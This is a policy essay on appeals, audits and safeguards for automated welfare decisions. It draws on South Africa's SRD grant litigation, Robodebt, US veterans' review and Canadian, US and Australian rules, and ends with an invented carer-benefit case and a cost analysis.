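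| Bank account | Deposits of more than R624 in the month | Someone who received a loan, or money meant for a relative |

From April 2022 people could apply only online. Between March and April, applications fell from over 15.8 million to 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The same regulations also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350, which the government raised to R624 after another lawsuit. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in successful applications to the new digital process, but that explanation is too simple given the lower income limit.

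An applicant had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, again online. Regulation 6(c) said that she "may not submit any evidence or information" that she had not given SASSA when she applied, but the application form had no place for additional evidence. Suppose SASSA refused a man's claim because his old job was still in the unemployment insurance database. A letter from his former employer would have settled the matter, but he could not have known he would need it when he applied, and he had no way to upload it. The rule then excluded the letter on appeal because he had not supplied it earlier. The tribunal's independence from SASSA did little to help him, because it could consider only the information the software had used.

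The Citizen's *SRD grant Sassa turns down 10 million appeals* reports the social development department's statement that about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals had succeeded. It also reports 112,000 successful appeals in the last financial year, which is less than 2% of 10 million, so the two figures probably cover different periods. John Mokoele, the department's director of appeals, credited better data checks and said, "Most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results". He meant this as a sign that the checks worked. But a tribunal that cannot receive the evidence would reject both good and bad appeals, and people who hear about the low success rate may stop appealing.

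### The judgment and the government's appeal

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the regulations in the High Court in Pretoria. The judge, Twala (2025), accepted that a scheme paying out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, but held that these must be reasonable and fair. He found that the online-only rule excluded people without smartphones, internet access or computer skills. The government had suggested that rural applicants could borrow a phone, perhaps from their chief, but he called this irrelevant.

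Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable. Twala found it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the government's own databases up to date. He held that the bank check was unfair because it doesn't account for why money was deposited. He also ruled that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, so a single gift would not count.

The government conceded that its appeal process was too narrow. It answered other objections by arguing that a future, wider process could correct mistaken refusals. Twala replied that the wait between an application and an appeal would harm people this poor. He repaired the two procedural rules by adding "or at the offices of the Agency" to the rule on applications and deleting "not" from the rule on evidence, so that appellants may submit new material.

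The judge went further with the automated checks and declared both of the regulations that authorised them invalid. That would leave SASSA relying mainly on the applicant's own declaration and a questionnaire. The finance ministry had warned that without the bank check the grant would go to people who don't need it. The applicants in the court case had proposed a milder alternative, under which SASSA would ignore the bank check's results until it had fixed the faults. SASSA could also ask a grant applicant about a deposit or an old job record before refusing her. This would keep a check against fraud and catch many errors before anyone had to appeal.

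Twala, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), gave the government leave to appeal, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that one judge asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The government's lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. They accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and have their information corrected. Appeals can correct these errors only if appellants may submit the correct information, which regulation 6(c) forbade.

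*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants' lawyers told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate and that 99% of appeals failed. The error rate is uncertain. A 2021 research paper quoted in the High Court judgment inferred a similar rate, 35%, from the age of the employment data and how often people change jobs. The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given judgment by 25 November 2026.

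### AI help for appellants

A claimant who cannot find an adviser can now ask a chatbot. If the single parent pastes in her decision letter, the chatbot may point out that 800 is exactly twice her usual wage and ask when the payments arrived. It can also explain the deadline, translate the letter and draft an appeal the same evening she opens the letter. Participants in the design studies wanted a person to give them much of this help.

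However, the chatbot has not seen the agency's file and may invent plausible details to fill the gap. If the claimant signs a draft that says her employer has confirmed the mistake, and the employer has not, the reviewer may start to doubt the payslip too. The chatbot may also cite a case that does not exist, as professionals' AI drafts have done, or apply another country's time limits. A claimant with a hopeless case may come away believing it is strong. Even an accurate draft can be unhelpful if it includes six pages on procedural fairness when two sentences and a payslip would be enough.

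Tribunals have to do some of this work. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, recently issued guidance on AI and moved its dismissal cases fully online. *AI, admin, and accessibility* (McNamara, 2026) presents the online process as a response to AI-assisted applications and the administrative burden they create. These disputes are with employers, but people can use the same AI tools to challenge a benefits agency.

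British benefit tribunals are also under pressure, though AI is at most part of the reason. *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*, from the advice website Benefits and Work, reports that people lodged 38,000 appeals between October and December 2025, up 12%. The tribunals cleared only 22,000, down 26%, and 99,000 cases were waiting. Those percentages imply about 4,000 more appeals than in the earlier period and nearly 8,000 fewer cases cleared. The drop in cases cleared therefore added about twice as much to the queue as the rise in appeals, whether or not AI helped write those appeals. Claimants won 58% of appeals, so most were not worthless.

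A ban on AI help would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who have no other help. It would also seem inconsistent from an agency that uses software to issue thousands of decisions a week. A better appeal form would reduce reviewers' work more than a ban. The form could ask which fact is wrong, what the correct fact is and which document proves it. It could also ask the appellant to confirm that she has checked each answer. A reviewer could then read three short answers instead of six pages.

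AI also cannot help people who have no phone. If agencies start to assume that every appellant has a chatbot, they may close the offices and telephone lines that the poorest claimants depend on.

### Easier appeals and limited capacity

In its strongest argument, the South African government told the appeal court that about 15 million people were on the grant system and that replacing automation with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". Appeals alone could cause such paralysis. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 10 million appeals, the work would take nearly 1.7 million hours, which is about a year of full-time work for 1,000 people.

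More appeals can also harm other appellants. At their late 2025 pace, Britain's tribunals would need more than a year to clear their queue even if nobody lodged another appeal. Someone who has lost her whole income may wait behind people disputing small sums. And if people can always add new evidence on appeal, some will take less care over their original application, leaving reviewers to do work that the first official should have done.

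These are good reasons to sort appeals, but not to make them difficult. An online-only form screens out people without a phone, and a short deadline screens out people who are ill or have moved, however strong their cases are. A rule against new evidence is reasonable only if applicants had a fair chance to supply everything the first time, which the South African form did not give them.

An agency can save more time by matching the review to the dispute. Suppose it receives 10,000 appeals, of which 6,000 concern an outdated job record and 4,000 need a proper hearing. At an hour each, they would take 10,000 hours. If an official can settle each job-record appeal in five minutes from a letter, those 6,000 take 500 hours and the total falls to 4,500. The agency must still pay the people who win, and for a finance ministry that may be the larger cost. The South African treasury estimated that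 the applicants' demands for a higher grant and income limit could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Courts may well hesitate to order spending on that scale, but the estimate is not a reason to stop someone who already qualifies from sending in his employer's letter.

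## Using appeals to find and correct faults in the whole system

A tribunal usually decides only the case in front of it. If the single parent wins her appeal, she gets her missing 200. But the instruction to count every payment in the month it arrives stays in the software, and next month it will cut the award of someone else whose wages came late.

This is how Robodebt continued despite losing cases at the tribunal. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts around 210 first-tier rulings against the scheme and 794,000 false debts.

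An agency can lose an appeal and still leave the fault in place without meaning to. The official who carries out the ruling may never speak to the system's engineers, and the file may record that the claimant won but not why. The agency may also persuade itself that the case was unusual. According to Carney, Australian social security departments have long dismissed tribunal rulings as inconsistent or relevant only to the facts of each case.

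### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, so it does not measure how often the agency is wrong across all its decisions.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, of which 8,000 are wrong. Five percent of the people with a wrong decision appeal, as do 0.5% of the people with a correct one. The tribunal never makes a mistake. The table compares this agency with two variations.

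| | Original example | Fewer wronged people appeal | Agency makes fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 8,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 5% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Appeals against right decisions | 460 | 460 | 490 |
| Overturn rate | 47% | 30% | 45% |
| Errors that stand | 7,600 | 7,800 | 1,600 |

In the original example, the agency gets 8% of its decisions wrong, but the tribunal overturns 47% of the decisions it sees. If it becomes harder for wronged people to appeal, the overturn rate falls to 30%. The agency could present this as progress, although 200 more errors go uncorrected. An agency with a quarter of the errors would have almost the same overturn rate as the first agency if its claimants found it easier to appeal.

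The odds that an appealed decision is wrong equal the odds that any decision is wrong, multiplied by how many times likelier people are to appeal a wrong decision than a correct one. In the original example, that is 8,000/92,000 × 10, or 0.87, which is the same as 400/460. Working back from the overturn rate to the error rate requires knowing the multiplier of 10. That multiplier cannot be calculated from appeals alone, because nobody has checked the decisions that went unchallenged.

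Reversals are more useful as clues to faults in other decisions. If the agency records the cause of each reversal and finds that 60 of the 400 involved late wages, it can look for the same fault in the other 99,140 decisions.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

An agency can also check its own decisions for errors before or after issuing them. The best test of this comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges hear veterans' appeals, mostly about disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can appeal to an independent court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. Human judges and lawyers, not AI, produced the decisions in this test.

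*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals from 2003 to 2016. One co-author, David Ames, had run the board's quality review office. The board randomly picked 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the team found a legal error, it wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the veteran received it.

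The team reviewed a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. The researchers compared how often veterans in each group appealed and how often the court sent their cases back to the board (a remand). Review had no appreciable effect on either. The estimates were precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the result.

The reviewers were very lenient. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, Daniel Ho and David Marcus report that the reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, the court reversed or remanded about three-quarters of them.

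The board had a reason to prefer lenient reviewers, because every error they flagged lowered the "accuracy rate" it reported to Congress. It reported a rate between 91% and 95% for over a decade, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019). Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design.

The three-quarters figure covers only decisions that veterans chose to appeal, so it does not mean that three-quarters of all approved decisions were faulty. At a reported accuracy of 94%, the team objected to about six drafts in every 100, so correcting all six would have changed the average outcome only slightly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a review that rarely objects, but it did not test a strict one.

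What counts as an error also affects the accuracy rate. In 2002 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, thought the board's figure was too low because the board counted formatting mistakes that would never lead the court to reverse a decision. By 2023 the problem was the opposite. Curda (2023), testifying for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits*, explained that reviewers now looked only for errors they considered "undebatable". The board reported 91.9% accuracy in 2022 for appeals under its newer procedure, while the court was remanding about 80% of the board decisions that reached it.

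Both percentages could be correct, since they come from different groups of cases judged by different standards. About three-quarters of the court's grounds for remand concerned inadequate explanations, and board officials objected that this standard was subjective. They have a point, because a poorly explained refusal may still be the right result. But they had not studied why the same criticism kept recurring. The board also did not check whether judges corrected the errors its reviewers found.

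### Audits that can find errors

The people who score decisions should not work for managers whose success depends on the score. They should also decide each case from the evidence before they see the agency's decision. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, guidance from the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, recommends combining methods such as random sampling and targeted review. It also advises agencies to report recurring problems to policymakers and to test periodically whether the checks achieve their purpose, as the veterans' study did.

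A random audit can be used to estimate the error rate across all decisions, but the overturn rate cannot. If auditors redo 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions and find 80 wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.3% to 9.7%. The agency can then estimate that it has made between 6,300 and 9,700 mistakes, though the auditors have identified only 80 of them.

Random samples are poor at finding rare faults. If a coding mistake affects 200 people out of 100,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain two of them on average, and about one sample in seven will contain none. Auditors should therefore also pick cases where errors are likely, such as claims with two wage payments in one month or decisions made just after a software update. They have to report these results separately, because cases chosen this way will have more errors than the rest.

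Some mistakes can't be detected from the file alone, so an auditor who reads only the payroll report may repeat the agent's mistake. She should contact some of the claimants in her sample and ask whether the facts are right.

### From one case to everyone affected

Once someone finds a fault, the agency needs a list of the people the fault harmed. With rule-based software, it can search for all decisions made under the faulty version of the rule and recalculate them. The agency that cut the single parent's award could search for everyone who received two wage payments in a month while the instruction was in force, and ask them when the payments were due.

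Errors from a predictive model are harder to trace, because a poor model may still have scored many people correctly. If the fault is in a data source, the agency can rescore everyone whose data came from it, but an official must then review the cases where the result would change. If the model itself is unsound, the official must reconsider every adverse decision that relied on it.

An Australian dispute over "income apportionment" shows how many people such a search can involve. A fortnight of work often overlaps two benefit fortnights. Carney reports that government computers misapplied the law on dividing earnings between the two, producing at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. After a tribunal panel ruled on the issue in 2024, the department suspended recovery of the debts fairly promptly.

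It was less clear how to correct them, because the tribunal panel and the Federal Court disagreed about the method. In 2026 the High Court held that if an official knows when someone received income but cannot establish when that person earned it, the date of receipt counts. By then Parliament had passed retrospective legislation, and there was a compensation scheme, which Carney calls arbitrary. If the department had recalculated every case immediately after the first ruling, it might have had to recalculate them all again. Suspending collection first protected people while the courts settled the law.

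The apportionment ruling was also the first test of a power that Australia created in response to Robodebt. The head of the Administrative Review Tribunal must now tell ministers, agencies and a supervisory council about systemic problems that emerge from appeals. When the tribunal refers a problem, the agency has three months to report what it has done. The tribunal referred the apportionment problem in December 2024, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney considers the power a considerable advance, but points out that nothing guarantees that an agency will fix the problem.

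A stricter rule would require an agency that loses on a general point either to apply the ruling to everyone or to appeal within a fixed time. Under that rule, Human Services could not have kept averaging incomes while quietly settling with the few people who won. If a single tribunal member mistakenly ruled against a lawful scheme, the agency could keep the scheme alive by appealing, provided it left similar debts uncollected until a higher body decided. Australia's tribunal now has a senior panel for significant cases, and other members, except judges, must take its rulings into account.

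Outsiders can press for a wider correction only if they know about the ruling. The tribunal can now publish anonymised reasons in social security cases. It finalised 4,358 such cases between October 2024 and June 2025, but by the end of July 2025 it had published only 104 decisions, or about 2%. Second-tier hearings used to be public but no longer are. An adviser who sees the same problem in three clients may still have no way to learn that 300 other people have it.

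In a collective action, people with the same complaint can sue together and share the cost of lawyers and experts. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the US veterans' court first agreed in August 2018 to hear class actions about systemwide problems. Veterans' groups soon brought cases over mass delays and rules that denied benefits for radiation exposure. Such actions can help people who would never have appealed alone, but they usually begin after the harm is done and take years. They also depend on funding, and Carney notes that no Australian law prevents a future government from barring public interest cases by legal aid bodies.

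### When to suspend a system

Robodebt reached 20,000 new cases a week. At that rate, a ten-week delay in stopping a faulty system adds 200,000 cases, so an agency should decide before launch what evidence would be enough for it to stop the system.

Australia's system for penalising jobseekers had no effective trigger for correcting faults. In April 2022 a change in the law gave decision-makers discretion over whether to cancel someone's payment for breaking certain requirements, but the software kept cancelling payments as if this were mandatory. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the department for taking ten months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem. Carney adds that the fault did not come to light through the tribunal.

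The benefits agency, Services Australia, has since promised to pause any system that stops meeting its "assurance and governance requirements". That wording leaves a lot of room for argument about when a system has failed, which a numerical threshold would reduce. For example, an agency might audit 200 adverse decisions a week and suspend the system if the error rate is clearly above 5%. If auditors find 18 errors, the estimated rate is 9%, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 14%, so the agency should suspend the system. If they find 12, the interval is about 3% to 10%, so the agency should immediately audit a larger sample and delay collecting any money until it has the result.

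The overturn rate would make a bad threshold, because an agency could stay below it by discouraging people with good cases from appealing. A percentage is also the wrong test for an unlawful rule. If a court rules that averaging cannot prove a debt, the agency should stop averaging even if its auditors have found few mistakes.

A threshold based on the size of each mistake could miss serious harm. Carney argues against regulating welfare systems by level of risk, citing the apportionment case, in which each fortnightly error looked small. Suppose 100,000 people each lose $8 a fortnight. After five years each has lost $1,040, and together they have lost $104 million.

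Suspending the system can hurt claimants if it stops their payments. The agency should halt new debts, cuts and penalties but keep existing payments going. It may then overpay some people, and a false alarm will cost money, which is a reason to audit enough cases to avoid one.

### Could audits replace appeals?

In 1974 the American legal scholar Jerry Mashaw described a "management side" of due process. According to *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026), he doubted that a right to be heard could by itself make mass decisions fair, and looked to the design, supervision and continuous improvement of the system. The paper revives his idea for American civil courts, where millions of people have procedural rights but cannot use them.

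This argument could be extended to support dropping most individual appeals, though Mashaw's modern supporters don't go that far. Appeals help only those who bring them, and correcting cases one by one takes a lot of work. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* reports that American veterans' supplemental claims, one of the ways to seek a different result after a decision, rose from 50,102 in fiscal year 2019 to 685,669 in 2025. Roughly half brought at least partial relief. Money spent on getting first decisions right might help more people than money spent on appeals.

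But an audit is an inefficient way to correct scattered mistakes. In the original example, the tribunal heard 860 appeals and corrected 400 errors. Auditors who checked 860 random decisions would find about 69 errors. If 3,000 of the 8,000 errors came from one fault, the sample would contain about 26 examples of it, and the agency could trace and correct the rest. The people affected by the other 5,000 errors would have no remedy unless their cases were in the sample.

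Many of those people know something the auditors don't. The carer, for example, knows that she spends nights at her father's house. An auditor who finds no record of those nights, or who accepts the agency's view that sleeping there is not care, will mark the refusal as correct.

People may also reject an accurate decision if they cannot challenge it. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that public acceptance of automated authority depends on reasons people can follow and a credible review, with remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". This argument is about public attitudes, so it would matter less to someone who cares only about reducing errors.

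Carney's more practical objection is that relying on management shows "heroic optimism" about officials' willingness to correct themselves, particularly when an automated scheme exists to save money. He wants a regulator that has enforcement powers and looks for harm without waiting for complaints. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions, but Carney found too little detail to be optimistic.

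He is just as doubtful that appeals are enough, because so few robodebts reached external review. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames and colleagues likewise conclude that neither courts nor internal management can ensure accuracy alone, and they propose combining the two with oversight by the people affected.

For a uniform arithmetical mistake, automatic correction is better than an appeal, because nobody should have to fill in a form to recover $8. The agency still needs appeals to check its auditors. An independent court had examined some of the same decisions as the veterans' board's reviewers, which allowed Ho and colleagues to tell that the reviewers were lenient. If veterans had not had the right to appeal to that court, Congress would have had only the board's own figure of 94%.

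## A record, explanation and review procedure for one agent-proposed decision

An agency has to fit notice, evidence, review and correction into one procedure that its staff can follow. This invented case shows one way to do it. The benefit, its rules and the figures are fictional.

Maria Costa looks after her mother and receives a carer's benefit of 300 euros a month. The law allows this only in months when she earns no more than 600 euros after necessary work expenses. A bakery's payroll report lists another woman named Maria Costa, with the same date of birth, who earned 700 euros a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The report gives no identity number, so an AI agent matched it to the carer's file by name and date of birth. The agent proposes to end the carer's benefit and recover 12 monthly payments, or 3,600 euros.

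### The check before notice

If a proposal relies on wages matched without an identity number, ordinary software should block it and pass the file to an official. She emails the bakery to ask for the number, which would usually settle whether the match is correct. Running the agent again would be less reliable, because it would probably accept the same match.

If the bakery hasn't replied after ten days, the agency still has only a suspicion. It may ask Costa about the wages, but because it bears the burden of proof, it cannot yet decide that they are hers.

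### A letter that Costa can contest

> 9 March 2026
>
> Dear Ms Costa,
>
> We are considering whether to end your carer's benefit and ask you to repay 3,600 euros. We have not decided yet, and we are still paying you.
>
> The Sol Bakery on Mill Street reported that it paid a Maria Costa with your date of birth 700 euros a month from March 2025 to February 2026. The report gives no identity number, so we do not know whether this person is you. We have asked the bakery, but it has not replied.
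>
> Under section 9 of the Carers Act, you cannot receive the benefit for a month in which you earn more than 600 euros after "the necessary costs of working". We deduct travel and work clothes, but not the cost of paying someone else to provide care. If these wages are yours, we overpaid you by 300 euros in each of 12 months, a total of 3,600 euros.
>
> Did you work for the Sol Bakery in those months? If not, please tell us. You do not have to prove it. If you did, please tell us if the amount is wrong or if you disagree with how we apply the law.
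>
> Please answer by 13 April by phone, by post, online or at any of our offices. Ana Reis is handling your case. We enclose the evidence we have used. If you do not reply, we will go back to the bakery. We will not treat your silence as proof.
>
> An AI system matched the report to your file and proposed the repayment. A person will make the decision. If you disagree with it, another official can review it, and you can then appeal to an independent tribunal. We will go on paying you and will not collect any money until any review and appeal have finished.

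The letter describes the weak point in the agency's evidence. If a dishonest claimant responds by denying having worked at the bakery, the agency will check with the bakery again, and the false denial would later be evidence of intent to deceive.

If the agency decides against her, it must write again with its findings and its answer to whatever she told it.

### Evidence for each finding

The agent has to attach evidence to every finding, and an official has to note what that evidence leaves open.

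| Finding | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A Maria Costa earned 700 euros a month | Payroll report, page 2 | Whether the bakery reported the right amount |
| She is the carer | Same name and date of birth | No identity number, and a different address |
| The earnings exceed the limit | Section 9 and the agency's list of costs | Whether paid care is a necessary cost |
| The carer received 300 euros in each of the 12 months | The agency's payment records | Nothing |

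A program can confirm that the report exists and contains the name, so it would approve the second finding. Only someone who asks whether a name and a birth date are enough to identify a person will see the problem.

Costa receives the file with the letter, without having to ask. The file contains the decision record, including the agent's match and the instruction that allowed matches without an identity number. The payroll report is awkward to disclose because it is about another woman. The agency can black out that woman's bank details and most of her address, but it should leave the workplace, dates and district visible so that Costa can see that the report is about someone else.

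### Payment, review and appeal

During the dispute, the agency keeps paying Costa 300 euros a month and collects nothing. Her need and the obvious doubt about the match both favour this arrangement under the *Mathews* test. If the wages were hers, though, each month would add 300 euros to her debt. She should therefore be able to pause the payments herself without the agency treating this as an admission.

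Suppose Costa replies that she has never worked at the bakery, and the official does not believe her. A reviewer from another team then takes the case and writes down her own finding about whose wages they are before reading the official's. The reviewer can require the bakery to answer and can replace the decision herself, without sending the case back to the agent. The bakery supplies an identity number that differs from Costa's, and the reviewer cancels the proposed debt.

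If she had upheld the decision, Costa could have gone to the tribunal. It would have heard new evidence, decided for itself whose wages they were, and put the burden of proof on the agency.

### Finding the other cases

The agency now lists every decision that relied on wages matched without an identity number, including those nobody disputed. It stops collecting the debts, asks the employers for the missing numbers and refunds anyone it wrongly charged. It also changes the instruction so that the agent doesn't make the same mistake next month.

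The other Maria Costa may need a correction too. Her wages went to the wrong file, so they may be missing from her own. If she receives a benefit, the agency may be overpaying her, and it should not penalise her for its own mistake.

### If Costa disputes the rule

Now suppose the wages are hers. She paid a neighbour 150 euros a month to sit with her mother while she worked. If that is a necessary cost of working, she earned 550 euros a month and owes nothing. Otherwise, she owes 3,600 euros.

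The most useful information in the letter is that the agency does not deduct the cost of paid care. The identity check and the payroll report do not help her, because nobody disputes the facts.

If an internal reviewer has to follow the agency's reading of the statute, Costa should be able to skip the review and go straight to the tribunal, which can decide what the statute means. The 2024 US recommendations by Landau and colleagues support her on this point, stating that an automated system's criteria must never displace those in the law. If the legal test is "medical necessity", for example, a person must be able to show it with factors the system left out.

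If Costa wins, the agency has to apply the ruling to other carers or appeal against it. Those carers are harder to find than the wrong matches because the agency never recorded what people paid for replacement care. A database search can't identify them, so the agency has to write to every carer whose earnings put her over the limit.

### Canada's directive

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments. It covers simple rules as well as machine learning, and the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even if an officer makes the final decision. The directive would therefore cover Costa's agent.

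Before launch, a department must complete and publish an assessment that places the system at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level depends partly on how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The levels range from I (little or no impact) to IV (often irreversible effects). A system that ends carers' benefits could plausibly be at Level II (moderate and probably reversible) or Level III (high and hard to reverse). It would need approval from the department's deputy head at Level III, but no approval at Level II.

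The strictest requirements in the April 2023 text include a human final decision and an individual explanation whenever a department denies a benefit. The explanation must cover the client's data, its source, the criteria and a justification, so it would be similar to Costa's letter. The lightest version requires only a published explanation of common results. Costa might learn from it that the agency checks payroll reports, but not that the agency had found one from a bakery.

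Clause 6.4.1 requires departments to tell clients about "any applicable recourse options" but creates no new right of appeal. The directive's penalties are measures under the Financial Administration Act, so a breach does not in itself give the client a remedy. GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes a further review of the directive. One change proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require officials to approve the impact assessment as well as publish it.

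### US federal rules and the 2024 recommendations

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the current US rules in a memo on 3 April 2025 (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). The memo replaced a Biden-era one and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, leaves more to each agency. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia.

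The memo's main duties apply to "high-impact" AI. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Costa's agent would qualify, but an agent that only picked her file for a check might not.

Epstein Becker Green's *New federal agency policies and protocols for artificial intelligence utilization and procurement* lists the minimum practices, which include testing before launch, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and "consistent remedies or appeals". The National Law Review reports that agencies must also pause or stop high-impact uses that do not comply. Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline passed in April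 2026. Agencies can waive the requirements if they publish the waiver.

The memo is addressed to federal agencies, but states ran the faulty systems in Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas. To close that gap, Landau and colleagues would have federal officials require states that run federal programmes to make their systems contestable.

Their recommendations are more detailed than the memo but have no legal force. They call on agencies to notify the public before adopting a system and to tell each person what she must show to contest a decision. They also call for an "off-ramp", a way to stop using a system if its decisions prove too hard to contest. They count a tool as making the decision if an official simply applies its score, as when a loan officer must refuse everyone with a credit score of 580 or less.

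### Australia's guidance, the planned framework and the Chaney bill

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* says Australian agencies "should" notify people when AI has materially influenced an action with a legal or significant effect on them, including by making a recommendation to an official. The notice should explain how to challenge the action, and the agency should have someone who can answer a tribunal's questions about it. The guidance supplements administrative law, which already binds agencies. It would not have covered Robodebt, which did not use AI.

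Binding disclosure rules start on 10 December 2026. OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026), from the country's information regulator, says organisations must then describe automated decisions in their privacy policies. Such a policy would tell Costa that the agency uses automated systems, but not that one had proposed her debt. Disclosure has been poor so far. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that only four of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so.

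The government is also preparing a general framework in response to the Robodebt Royal Commission. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reproduces the two recommendations behind the framework, 17.1 on a consistent legal framework and 17.2 on an auditing body. In both, the Commission asked the government only to "consider" these steps. The department found 46 acts that authorise automation, with differing safeguards. Its public consultation closed in January 2025, but a spokesperson said in September 2026 that consultations were continuing, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

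On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on automated decision-making. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes a single standard for the whole government, including human override of high-risk decisions and a right to fast review. A machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that agencies would have to assess risks and explain decisions, and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman would gain audit powers. The government is unlikely to support the bill.

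The policy paper behind it, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), covers rule-based software as well as AI. It proposes letting an external reviewer remake a high-risk decision by hand, without having to put the case through the same tool again. Costa's tribunal needs this power. The paper also cites a survey showing strong support, but all 761 respondents came from Chaney's constituency, so it is weak evidence of national support.

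### How the instruments compare with the design

| | Canada's directive | US memo | 2024 US recommendations | Australian guidance | Chaney's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds federal departments | Binds federal agencies, with waivers | None | Advice | Bill before parliament |
| Check before notice | Validation of data | Testing before launch | Trials on real cases | None | Risk assessment of the system |
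| Letter | Individual explanation for higher-impact refusals | Not in the listed practices | What she must show to win | AI's role and her review rights | Notice and a meaningful explanation |
| File | Government access to software for audits | Not in the listed practices | Records, and sometimes code and data | None | Technical explanation on request |
| Payment during the dispute | None | Not in the listed practices | None | None | None |
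| Power to replace the decision | Human final decision at higher levels | Human oversight | A reviewer must hear factors the system left out | Existing rights | Override for high-risk uses |
| Independent appeal | Existing rights | "Remedies or appeals" | Existing rights, made easier to use | Existing rights | A new decision by an external reviewer |
| Search for similar cases | Monitoring of outcomes | Continued monitoring | Monitoring of challenges | None | Audits by the Ombudsman |

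The most serious gap is payment during a dispute. An appeal that succeeds after four months comes too late for someone who could not pay her rent in the second month. The Royal Commission recommended pausing the recovery of disputed debts, but not in recommendations 17.1 or 17.2, so a framework built only on those two could omit the pause.

Monitoring also does not replace a search for similar cases. It may show that 6% of matches are wrong, but it does not require the agency to find and repay the people affected.

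### Cost and delay

Suppose the agency handles 1,000 proposals like Costa's a year, and 60 of them are based on someone else's wages. An official spends ten minutes checking each match and catches 45 of the 60. Of the people who receive letters, 200 dispute the debt, including the other 15 who owe nothing. Each internal review takes an hour, and 40 cases go on to the tribunal, where each takes five hours. The checks, reviews and tribunal cases take about 567 hours in total, which costs about 28,000 euros at 50 euros an hour.

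Ten days for the bakery, 35 days for Costa's reply and 14 days for the review add up to about two months. If the agency pays all 200 people 600 euros each while they wait, it spends 120,000 euros. It owed 9,000 euros of that to the 15 people. If it never recovers a quarter of the remaining 111,000 euros, it loses another 28,000 euros. The procedure therefore costs about 56 euros per proposal.

Without the procedure, the agency would have demanded 216,000 euros from 60 people who owed nothing. The financial case is much weaker if errors are rare. If only one match in 1,000 were wrong, the agency would spend nearly as much on the procedure but prevent only one false debt of 3,600 euros. It would then have to justify the procedure by its duty to that person, and it might reasonably reserve the full check for uncertain matches.

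Disputes may also become more common. Boughey (2026) writes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many tribunals and complaints bodies. If 400 people disputed their debts instead of 200, the reviews alone would take another 200 hours.

### A shorter version for small decisions

Staff time alone averages 28 euros a case in this example, which would be hard to justify for a debt of 20 euros. The agency could match the procedure to what the person might lose.

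| What she could lose | Before the decision | If she disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the decision gives her all she asked for | The agent may decide alone | Ordinary correction |
| Up to 50 euros in total | A short notice with the fact, its source and the sum | An official corrects it by phone within a week |
| A larger sum, or repeated cuts that add up to one | A letter like Costa's and an official's decision | Full review and appeal, with payments continuing |
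| Her main income, her home or her care, or a finding of fraud | An official also speaks to her and establishes the facts first | The same, with a hearing before she loses anything |

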